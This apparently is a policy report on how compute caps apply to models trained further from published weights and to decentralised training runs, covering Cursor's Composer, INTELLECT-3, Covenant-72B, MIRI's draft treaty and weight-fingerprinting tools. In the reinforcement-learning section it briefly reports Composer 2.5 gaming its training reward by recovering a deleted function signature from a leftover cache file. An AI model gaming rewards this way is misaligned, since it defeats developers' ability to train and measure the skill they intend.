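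Continued pre-training can matter more for its effect on later training than for its immediate gains. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment on a smaller Qwen coding model. The company gave copies of the model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, fine-tuned each briefly, and then applied identical reinforcement learning to all of them. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three points from one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that B can't value its pre-training separately from the reinforcement learning that follows.

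### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning costs more per token than pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up its compute as follows, for N active parameters:

| Step | FLOP per token of an attempt |
|---|---|
| The model writes the attempt | 2N |
| A fixed reference copy reads it, to keep the model from drifting too far | 2N |
| Training updates the weights | 6N |
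| Total | 10N |

A rule that counted only the operations that update weights would miss 40% of this compute, and even more if an inspector went by the chips in use. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American start-up Prime Intellect used 60 servers to train the model of that name from an open base, with 44 writing attempts and 16 learning from them.

Further training can improve a model substantially with relatively little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. That training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training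 would have changed almost nothing. This is consistent with the Chinchilla formula, in which 10% more text shrinks the data term by under 3%. But o1-high also writes out much longer reasoning before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from compute that its users pay for and that is not included in any training ledger.

These results show that what researchers believed two years earlier is out of date. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Pistillo and Villalobos added that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, so they expected the 15% line to work. If Epoch AI's guess about o1-high is right, that model's reasoning training would have fallen below the line and would not have counted.

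Reinforcement learning is also limited by its tasks. A program or another model must be able to score them, and the base model must already succeed at some of them to earn any reward. As the model improves, it needs harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company created harder ones, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from working software, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model earned the reward on some of these tasks without using the intended skill, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

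Researchers disagree about whether the base model also limits how much further training can improve it. Several papers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a model's average score should rise during training while its best result out of several attempts stays flat. Cursor tracked both on tasks held back from Composer 2's training and found that both rose. That is good evidence against a fixed limit in coding, though it comes from the developer and the tasks were much like those used in training. Reliability alone still matters for risk, since a model that succeeds every time is more useful to a criminal than one that succeeds once in fifty tries.

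### Enlarging the network

B can get past the limit set by network size by adding parameters. It inserts new layers or widens the old ones, sets the new weights so that the larger model starts close to where the smaller one stopped, and then trains the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in 2025 that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, but they cautioned that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings.

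They recommended that regulators allow for the compute saved by enlarging an existing model instead of training one from scratch. If a developer spends c FLOP on the expansion and saves a fraction s, the equivalent from-scratch figure is c / (1 − s). An expansion would then count as 10^25 FLOP after between 2.4×10^24 and 8×10^24 actual FLOP, depending on s. That range is too wide for regulators to enforce a cap on models close to it.

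A later paper, *μpscaling small models* (2026), reports a saving of 83%, just above the top of that range. A network enlarged from a smaller trained one needed 6.5×10^18 FLOP to match the final loss of a from-scratch run that used 3.8×10^19. The reported saving excludes the compute used to tune settings on the small network. The from-scratch run was also about a quarter of a million times smaller than a cap of 10^25 FLOP, so the saving may not hold at larger scales.

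A published model's weights can help train a new model even when the design changes. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) tested models that pass their input through the same layers many times. One started from the layers of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and another from random weights, and both trained on 120 billion tokens. The Llama-based model's loss was higher at first but then stayed consistently lower than the other's.

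The largest percentage of compute that a published base can save shrinks as the target model grows. Suppose A's base saves at most the compute used to train it, 9×10^24 FLOP. It can then save 76% only on a model that would take up to 1.2×10^25 FLOP from scratch, and 20% only on one that would take up to 4.5×10^25. Growth in training compute is one good reason for the judgement in Barnett's 2023 title, *The Limited Benefit of Recycling Foundation Models*. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, a base from last year's frontier can replace at most a fifth of the compute in a new frontier run, and one from two years ago at most 4%. Recycling makes more sense for a firm whose compute budget is close to the publisher's or below it.

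### Cursor's continuation of Kimi K2.5

In 2026, Cursor built Composer 2, the model for its coding agent, from published weights. It compared three Chinese open models, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and chose Kimi, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pre-training on mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate its users' sessions. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, VentureBeat reported. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint.

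Cursor's further training therefore used three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. Cursor doesn't give FLOP figures, but the formula gave about 3×10^24 for the original Kimi K2. If that is the base's compute, Composer 2 took about 1.2×10^25 FLOP in total, of which Cursor added 9×10^24, and Composer 2.5 took about 2×10^25, of which Cursor added 1.7×10^25.

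The base, and everything calculated from it, would be higher if it included the further training Moonshot did to turn K2 into K2.5. Cursor may also have measured its shares in chip time or money. Reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining, so in that case Cursor would have added less FLOP than estimated. Even so, only a large error would bring Cursor's addition down to a third of the base, the EU's threshold for counting as a new provider.

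Willison (2026) quotes a Moonshot statement that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Composer 2.5 is available only in Cursor's own products, so Moonshot didn't get the improved weights back through a public release.

### What the added compute achieved

| Continued model | Test | Comparison model | Continued model's score |
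|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | CursorBench | Kimi K2.5, 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench | Kimi K2.5, 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi K2.5, 65.1 | 73.7 |
| INTELLECT-3 | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | GLM-4.5-Air, 82.0 | 88.0 |
| INTELLECT-3 | LiveCodeBench | GLM-4.5-Air, 61.5 | 69.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | GPQA | GLM-4.5-Air, 73.3 | 74.4 |

Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and which most resembles the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs in several programming languages, Moonshot reports 73.0 for the base model, Kimi K2.5, using its own test set-up. Composer 2 scored 0.7 points higher after further training that used three times the base model's compute. Cursor calls the two models' performance on this test similar.

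The extra training brought a model from well behind the best closed systems to near them, at least at coding. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). Composer 2.5 later reached 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on an index of coding agents. Cursor also changed its training methods between the two versions, so compute explains only part of the improvement.

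Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had only pre-trained, but the table compares it with Z.ai's own finished model. The gains therefore show how much better Prime Intellect's post-training was than Z.ai's, and the gain over the raw base was presumably much larger. INTELLECT-3 also beat Z.ai's GLM-4.5, a model three times its size, on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Its scores were still rising when training stopped.

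Senghaas and colleagues don't report total operations, but we can estimate them from their settings. The first round of fine-tuning used about 217 billion tokens, which took about 1.6×10^22 FLOP. Each step of reinforcement learning used 256 problems with 16 attempts each, at most 65,536 tokens long, and took about 25 minutes. If the whole two-month project had consisted of such steps, with every attempt at full length, it would have taken about 1.1×10^23 FLOP. The formula undercounts very long texts, but most attempts were presumably shorter than the maximum. Z.ai's base model would have taken 1.1×10^24 FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, and 2.4×10^24 if on as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the further training added perhaps 5% to 10% at most to the base model's compute.

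Counting by chips instead of tokens gives a much higher figure. At the utilisation usual in pre-training, the project's 512 Nvidia H200 chips would have performed about 10^24 FLOP over its two months, roughly as much as training the base model took. The difference probably comes from trial runs and from chips waiting on memory while generating attempts one token at a time. An inspector with only the chip records would classify Prime Intellect as a provider under the EU's one-third test, even though the token logs put it below the threshold.

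Much of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning data was reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1-0528, which isn't part of GLM's lineage. Some of INTELLECT-3's ability therefore came from compute that neither Z.ai nor Prime Intellect used.

### Consequences for the ledger rules

The next table applies a cap of 10^25 FLOP to the four cases, using the estimates above.

| | R1-Zero | INTELLECT-3 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
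|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, FLOP | 3×10^24 | 1.1 to 2.4×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 3×10^24 |
| Added, FLOP | 6×10^23 | up to about 10^23 | 9×10^24 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Transfer | within | within | over | over |
| Reset | within | within | within | over |
| Freeze, one third of base | within | within | over | over |
| Freeze, 10^23 | over | near the limit | over | over |

R1-Zero made the largest gain, in mathematics, and only the strictest rule would have prevented its training. Composer 2's continued training used fifteen times as much compute for smaller gains, and only the reset rule would have allowed it. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the starting points explain much of the difference in gains. R1-Zero's base had no reasoning training, while Composer 2's base, Kimi K2.5, was already a finished model. When reinforcement learning is first applied to a raw base, each FLOP is worth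 far more than one FLOP of pre-training, but this ratio, r, falls as the easy gains run out.

Under a freeze, an allowance set as a share of the base model's compute would permit most of the gains that take little compute and block those that take a lot. A fixed allowance of 10^23 operations would come closer to blocking the low-compute gains, but only until better methods produce R1-Zero's result with less compute. A regulator that wanted an allowance to limit capability would have to consider how the base had already been trained. It could give a raw base a smaller allowance than a finished model, or require the publisher to do some reinforcement learning before release, so that the most valuable gains aren't left to outsiders. It would then have to judge training methods as well as count operations, and much of the appeal of a compute rule was that it avoided such judgments.

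The evidence for resetting the ledger is stronger when B only trains a network of fixed size on more text. The size term in the loss formula limits what B can gain, so 10^25 FLOP of extra pre-training on A's model should produce a weaker model than one trained from scratch with the same total compute. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where Cursor saw no ceiling, and it no longer applies if B enlarges the network. A regulator could reset the ledger only while the parameter count stays the same, and count the base model's full compute once B adds parameters. Anyone with access to B's weights can check the parameter count. MIRI's treaty would need a similar clause, because its definition leaves unclear whether an enlarged copy of DeepSeek-V3 is still a model that existed before the treaty or a new one with ten times the allowance.

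Transfer adds the base model's compute to that of the further training. This sum is about right when the second developer continues training as the first would have, and when it enlarges a base that is worth roughly the compute used to train it. The sum overstates models with an old base or a narrow specialism, and understates reinforcement learning on a raw base. For heavy continued training, it works better than the alternatives. Composer 2's total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP is at least a fair description of the effort behind the model, whereas a reset ledger would count only the 9×10^24 FLOP of further training and a frozen one only the base's 3×10^24.

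How much the choice matters also depends on how long firms keep building on other companies' base models. Cursor is already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, or about 2×10^26 FLOP if the multiple refers to Composer 2.5. Kimi K2.5 would have supplied 1.5% of that. Cursor may also have had commercial reasons, such as not wanting to depend on a Chinese supplier, but the decision fits Barnett's argument. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have prohibited it. Firms at the cap couldn't switch to training a much larger model from scratch, so continuing to train other companies' models would stay attractive for much longer than it does without a cap.

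Per-run caps are also hard to apply when training is continuous. Cursor trains Composer partly on real users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. A regulator could treat each version as a new run with its own full cap, or all of them as one run that never ends, because nothing in the training itself marks where one run stops and the next begins.

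## How large a training run computers spread across the internet can carry

A continuation the size of Composer 2's takes thousands of chips working for months, and a regulator can usually find thousands of chips in one building. Decentralised training would make them harder to find, because it trains one model on computers in many places, connected by ordinary internet links. The largest decentralised runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest data-centre runs. But decentralised runs are growing, and a group that starts from published weights needs much less compute than one that starts from scratch.

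### Why training usually happens in one place

A model learns from its data in batches. In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Each group calculates how every weight should change, and the groups average their results before continuing. Without the averaging, their copies would soon differ. Chips exchange these results several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

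Each exchange is large because it includes one number for every weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Sending the changes and receiving the average, at 32 bits per number, would take

2 × (671×10^9) × 32 ÷ (60×10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

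or about eight days for one update. V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last around 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

A large company can avoid the problem by laying fast fibre between its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Such a run raises no new question for a compute ledger, because one firm controls all the chips and can add up their operations.

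### Low-communication training

Most projects that use the ordinary internet build on a method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, which works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference to the others.
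4. All the sites average the differences, apply the average to the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

In the fourth step, the sites usually also carry over some of the direction of earlier rounds (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025). If a round lasts 100 steps, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight sites could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

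The copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them gives a worse model than training one on all the data. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. A ledger entry of 10^25 FLOP would then overstate what the sites had made, because a single data centre could match it with about 1.7×10^24 FLOP.

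The sites can also send less in each exchange by storing each number in fewer bits and sending only the largest changes. The company Covenant AI used both techniques to train its model Covenant-72B on chips from volunteers and paid contributors. It divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). That took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site added the changes it hadn't sent to the next round's, so little was lost. Because a round lasted 30 steps, the sites sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step.

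Two other methods help with larger models. In the first, sites keep training while they exchange the model one part at a time, so the chips rarely wait. In the second, which the company Pluralis Research favours, each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next site. This lets machines with little memory take part. It also suits big models, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data to pass on but quadruples the computation.

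### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips in 14 nodes, where a node is one participant's machine or cluster. Nous Research, another start-up, trained Consilience on its Psyche network in 2025. Both companies approved participants in advance. Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips join, and used up to 20 nodes at a time. All three runs started from random weights. The table compares their compute with Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP and with the thresholds from earlier sections. Those are the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts under MIRI's treaty, the treaty's limits of 10^23 for further training and 10^24 for new models, and the example cap of 10^25.

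| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 | Against 10^22 | Against 10^23 | Against 10^24 | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 0.01% | 6 times | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 0.06% | 29 times | 2.9 times | 29% | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 73 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 0.1% | 48 times | 4.8 times | 48% | 5% |
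| Marin 535B (donated compute) | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 0.5% | 250 times | 25 times | 2.5 times | 25% |

The figures for Consilience and Marin come from the formula for pre-training compute. The figure for Covenant-72B comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman described it in May 2026 as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Marin isn't decentralised. The non-profit Open Athena is training it with compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of pre-training, three months after the announcement. That one donor supplied about five times as much compute as Covenant's entire network.

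Covenant-72B performs about as well as models of its size from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short passage, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Llama 2 70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant AI could draw on three more years of work on training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow internet links.

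The run's links may also have been faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report that nodes trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, with download speeds of at most "500 Mb/s". By their settings, each node produced about 2 gigabytes of changes per round, so with 20 nodes each had to download about 38 gigabytes. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second but a little over 70 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, so they probably meant megabytes. A business can buy a link that fast, about 4 gigabits a second, but few homes have one. If they did mean megabytes, the run is better evidence about small data centres working together than about people's computers at home.

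At the average participation of 16.9 nodes, the same settings imply about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days of training.

### How far Epoch AI expects it to grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that compute in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B, which appeared three months later, fell within the range Epoch AI had given for the largest decentralised runs, 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP. Three months is too short to show that growth has slowed, but Covenant-72B doesn't support a 20-fold rate either.

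Epoch AI doesn't expect slow links to be the main obstacle. It estimates that, with more compression, the links behind INTELLECT-1 could have carried a model eight times as large. Larger models also need more data, so the run could have used about 64 times the compute, or 4×10^24 FLOP. Continuing to train while the computers exchange updates might allow another fourfold increase, to 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Developers have not yet tested all these techniques together at that scale.

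The harder problem is finding enough chips. Epoch AI compares two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin may be the closer comparison for Covenant AI, which also rewarded contributors through a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised groups are unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier developers this decade.

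Epoch AI's conclusion is less reassuring for a compute cap, because it compares decentralised runs with a frontier that grows every year, while a cap stays fixed. At 20-fold growth a year, decentralised runs would go from the size of Covenant's to 10^24 FLOP in three months and 10^25 in a year. A network as large as Folding@home could pass 10^25 without growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade if decentralised training keeps scaling.

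### Starting from published weights

At Covenant's pace, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 17 months. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1-Zero used roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, which the same network could do in a little over three months if its chips ran as efficiently as they do in pre-training. Releasing V3's weights therefore gives a decentralised group a base model that it probably couldn't have trained, and the reinforcement learning that remains is about as large a run as it can manage.

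Reinforcement learning also divides up well. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, most participants only ran the model. They downloaded a recent copy of the weights, had it attempt problems, and sent back the attempts. A smaller group of machines scored the attempts, updated the weights and distributed the new version. Participants could keep working with a copy that was a few updates old, so nobody had to wait for the network. An attempt several thousand words long is tens of kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters are about 32 gigabytes even at one byte each.

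INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 nodes, is the largest decentralised run of this kind that Epoch AI found. It is also the clearest case of a decentralised continuation. Prime Intellect started it from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The participants who produced attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A ledger that recorded only the updates would therefore omit the 80% of the compute that ran on participants' computers.

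The run showed that the method can be carried out, but not that it improves a model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, and that the cause might be the decentralised set-up or a more general flaw in how developers apply reinforcement learning. Further training did improve INTELLECT-3, but it ran on a single cluster.

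Model size is another limit, because a site that trains a full copy needs enough memory for all the weights, and the largest open models have over a trillion. Pluralis's approach would avoid this, but its largest models have about 8 billion weights. For now, decentralised groups can continue training smaller open models more easily than the strongest ones.

Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter more if today's publishers stopped releasing weights, because it would offer another way to produce strong open models. Groups training this way would then have to do the pre-training themselves or keep building on the last good published model.

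### The treaty's rule for small clusters

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits chips as well as FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

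The chip limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58×10^16 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, and MIRI assumes that the chips reach half of it in practice, which gives 1.58×10^16 again. At that rate, the cluster takes

- 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval
- 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model
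- two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit for a new model.

A two-year run would be hard to keep secret, and the model would be out of date by the end unless the treaty had also slowed progress elsewhere. Both problems are much smaller for a 73-day run. The rule therefore protects the cap on new models better than the smaller allowance for published ones, which a single unmonitored cluster could exceed in that time. The treaty's technical body could reduce the permitted cluster size, and MIRI mentions eight H100s as a possible limit. That would double the time to 146 days, but inspectors would have to look for many more clusters.

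Several permitted clusters working together would train faster than one, though being in separate places would reduce the gain. Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that they could exceed 10^24 FLOP and recommends a memory limit like the one MIRI announced in April.

The treaty already forbids this cooperation, because its third condition covers chips that perform a workload together and sets no minimum speed or distance. The 25-gigabit limit alone would miss it, since even Covenant's links seem to have carried only about 4. Under the third condition, two clusters of ten H100s in different cities that exchange updates every 20 minutes form one cluster of 20 and must move to a declared facility. Likewise, INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes of eight H100s would have been a single cluster of 112. Each of Covenant's nodes would have been over the chip limit by itself, because eight B200s are equal to about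 18 H100s. A separate article bans networking small sets of chips to get round the rule, or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring. The weakness is therefore in detecting such a network.

It is less clear whether the treaty's wording covers work shared through published weights. Suppose B trains DeepSeek-V3 on a permitted cluster and publishes the result, and C downloads it and continues training on another. No network connects their chips, and B and C may never have been in contact. Or suppose ten groups separately train copies of V3, and someone else averages the results. The averaging is the last step of a DiLoCo round, but one that lasted months and whose participants didn't know they were taking part. Copies trained separately for that long would probably average badly, and researchers have mostly tested rounds of up to a few hundred steps. The phrase "networked to perform workloads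 together" seems to require some common plan, and a public model page lets people build on each other's training without one. The treaty could cover these cases only by adding up the FLOP used along a model's lineage.

Read literally, the clause is also too broad. At its peak, Folding@home ran a workload across about 280,000 graphics chips, which count as AI chips under the treaty's definition. Together they would form a covered cluster about 150 times the permitted size, though nobody was training an AI model. The technical body would need to exempt such projects or limit the clause to AI work.

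### Who would be the responsible developer

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to separate distributed from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, as they use the term, one organisation coordinates chips in several places, while in decentralised training the community provides the chips and nobody is in charge. A regulator can treat the organisation behind a distributed run like any other large developer, but might find no obvious point of accountability in a decentralised run, and nobody able to shut the model down. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

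Covenant-72B comes closer than most to having no one in charge, because anyone could join without approval and at least 70 participants did. But Lidin and colleagues still directed the run. They chose the model's design and training data, changed the training schedule when participation fell, and reduced the size of the updates when progress stalled late in the run. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and selected which ones to include. Covenant AI then published the result under its own name. The EU's approach usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, which here would most likely be Covenant AI.

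If a per-developer cap assigned each chip owner only the compute from its own chips, a run of any size could stay under the cap, provided that enough people joined. For example, if at least 70 participants shared Covenant's 4.8×10^23 FLOP, the average share was less than 7×10^21, below the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the whole run to the coordinator. It could also assign the total to the model, as a per-lineage cap does, without first deciding who the developer was.

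The total depends on whether rejected work counts. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, but the validator accepted work from only 16.9. If the participants whose work was rejected trained for as long as the others, and the reported token count leaves out their work, the network performed about 6.9×10^23 FLOP, 44% more than the formula gives. The rejected work didn't improve the model, which is a good reason to leave it out, but an inspector who added up the participants' chip records would find the higher figure.

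Making every participant responsible for the whole run would discourage the uses that Kryś and colleagues consider most valuable. They suggest that owners of private data, such as conversations or car telemetry, could help train a shared model without handing the data over, and that collectively owned models could offset the power of a few large companies. A carmaker that contributed one node would be unlikely to accept liability for a run it didn't design. Requiring participants only to check that the run has a registered coordinator would burden them less and give networks a reason to name one.

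*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for a network to train and run a model collectively without any member ever holding all of it. No member could publish the full weights, so any further training would have to happen inside the network. Anyone who could see the network's records could easily trace the model's lineage, but a regulator that wanted to stop the training would have to reach enough members to make the model stop working.

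## Whether regulators can trace a model's origins and the compute added later

Few models have records like those of such a network. To apply transfer or a freeze to firm B, a regulator needs to know which weights B started from and how many operations B added. The finished model retains evidence of its starting weights, which anyone with a copy can look for, but evidence of the added operations is mostly in the records of whoever ran the chips.

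### What model-sharing sites record

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model name the one they built it from. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected data on all 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025 and found the field filled in for 29.6%. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, so the share of models that omit a parent is smaller than 70%.

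Uploaders can also describe a model's origins in its model card, a free-text page about the model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, reported that over 60% of models lack a card, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 33%. The gap may depend on whether uninformative cards count as missing. In an earlier study of about 800,000 models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), 36% had no card, and the figure reached 60% only when the researchers added cards with no useful information about the model's parent. They also read 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. Many named only the original base model.

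That omission would matter under transfer. If C builds on B's version but C's card lists only A, B's 6×10^24 FLOP is missing from C's ledger. Laufer and colleagues describe a model family that starts from an IBM Granite model and has 147 members over five generations. They also found that cards tend to get shorter from parent to child, so the models with the most accumulated training tend to have the least documentation.

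A law could make the field compulsory, and people who reuse models would welcome that, according to a survey in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). Experience with licences suggests that such a law would achieve little without enforcement. Common open-source licences already require anyone who passes on a model to keep its copyright notice, yet Jewitt and colleagues found that only 5.75% of applications using a properly documented model had done so. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling the gaps automatically, partly from each model's configuration file. This would help when developers leave out information through carelessness, but a developer with something to hide can edit the file.

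Even a complete family tree of models would show only where each model came from. The metadata Laufer and colleagues list covers licences, languages, tasks and downloads, but not training compute.

The gaps matter less for a cap than the percentages suggest, because hardly any of these models are large enough to approach one. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. A regulator could keep its own register of only those models and their larger descendants.

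### Comparing weights

If B names no parent, or the wrong one, a regulator can compare B's weights with those of published models. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately this way end up with unrelated weights, even if they perform alike. Further training usually changes each weight only a little.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares models by their attention matrices, which determine how much each earlier token matters. It measures how widely the values in these matrices spread at each layer and plots the results as a curve from the first layer to the last. It then rescales the curves to remove the effect of model size and calculates how closely two models' curves match. In July 2025 the paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7,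 according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Huawei denied having built on Qwen, the analysis code went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for disputes over a model's origins. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, instead of the roughly 15 gigabytes in a model with 7 billion parameters, and compares the sample with 37 known base models. This takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. None of 107 wrong pairings crossed its reporting threshold.

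These samples are small. With no errors in 107 tries, the true rate of false accusations could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), and with 13 successes out of 13, the tool might still miss one parent in five. The test also left out sister models from the same family, which are the hardest wrong answers to rule out. A regulator applying transfer would need to tell these models apart, because B's headroom depends on whether it started from A's original or from someone's improved version. The tool can report a tie when a model matches two candidates equally well, such as two releases of Mistral 7B.

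*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares more than 110 pairs of models. Three older tests recognised when two models shared a base, but they often couldn't distinguish models trained separately at different sizes in one company's series from unrelated models. A false match would add one model's compute to the ledger of another that wasn't built from it. The paper's own method separates these cases and also detects differences within a family, such as the amount of fine-tuning data. Its similarity score doesn't show which model came first, but release dates would usually settle that.

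### Heavy training, merging and disguise

Traces of A fade as B trains further. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for a trace that lasts longer. They found that a network's random starting values make it favour certain outputs even before training, and that a weak form of this bias survives training. To compare two models, they feed random inputs to both and test whether the biases match more closely than they would by chance.

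The table shows Li and colleagues' results for models that various developers made from Meta's Llama 2 7B. The p-value is the probability that unrelated models would match so closely by chance, and they count anything below 0.01 as a match. The last column compares the weights number by number, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation.

| Model | Further training, tokens | p-value of the bias test | Direct comparison of weights |
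|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 10^−41 | 0.998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4×10^−100 | 1.000 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 5×10^−4 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 2×10^−3 | 0.686, counted as a miss |

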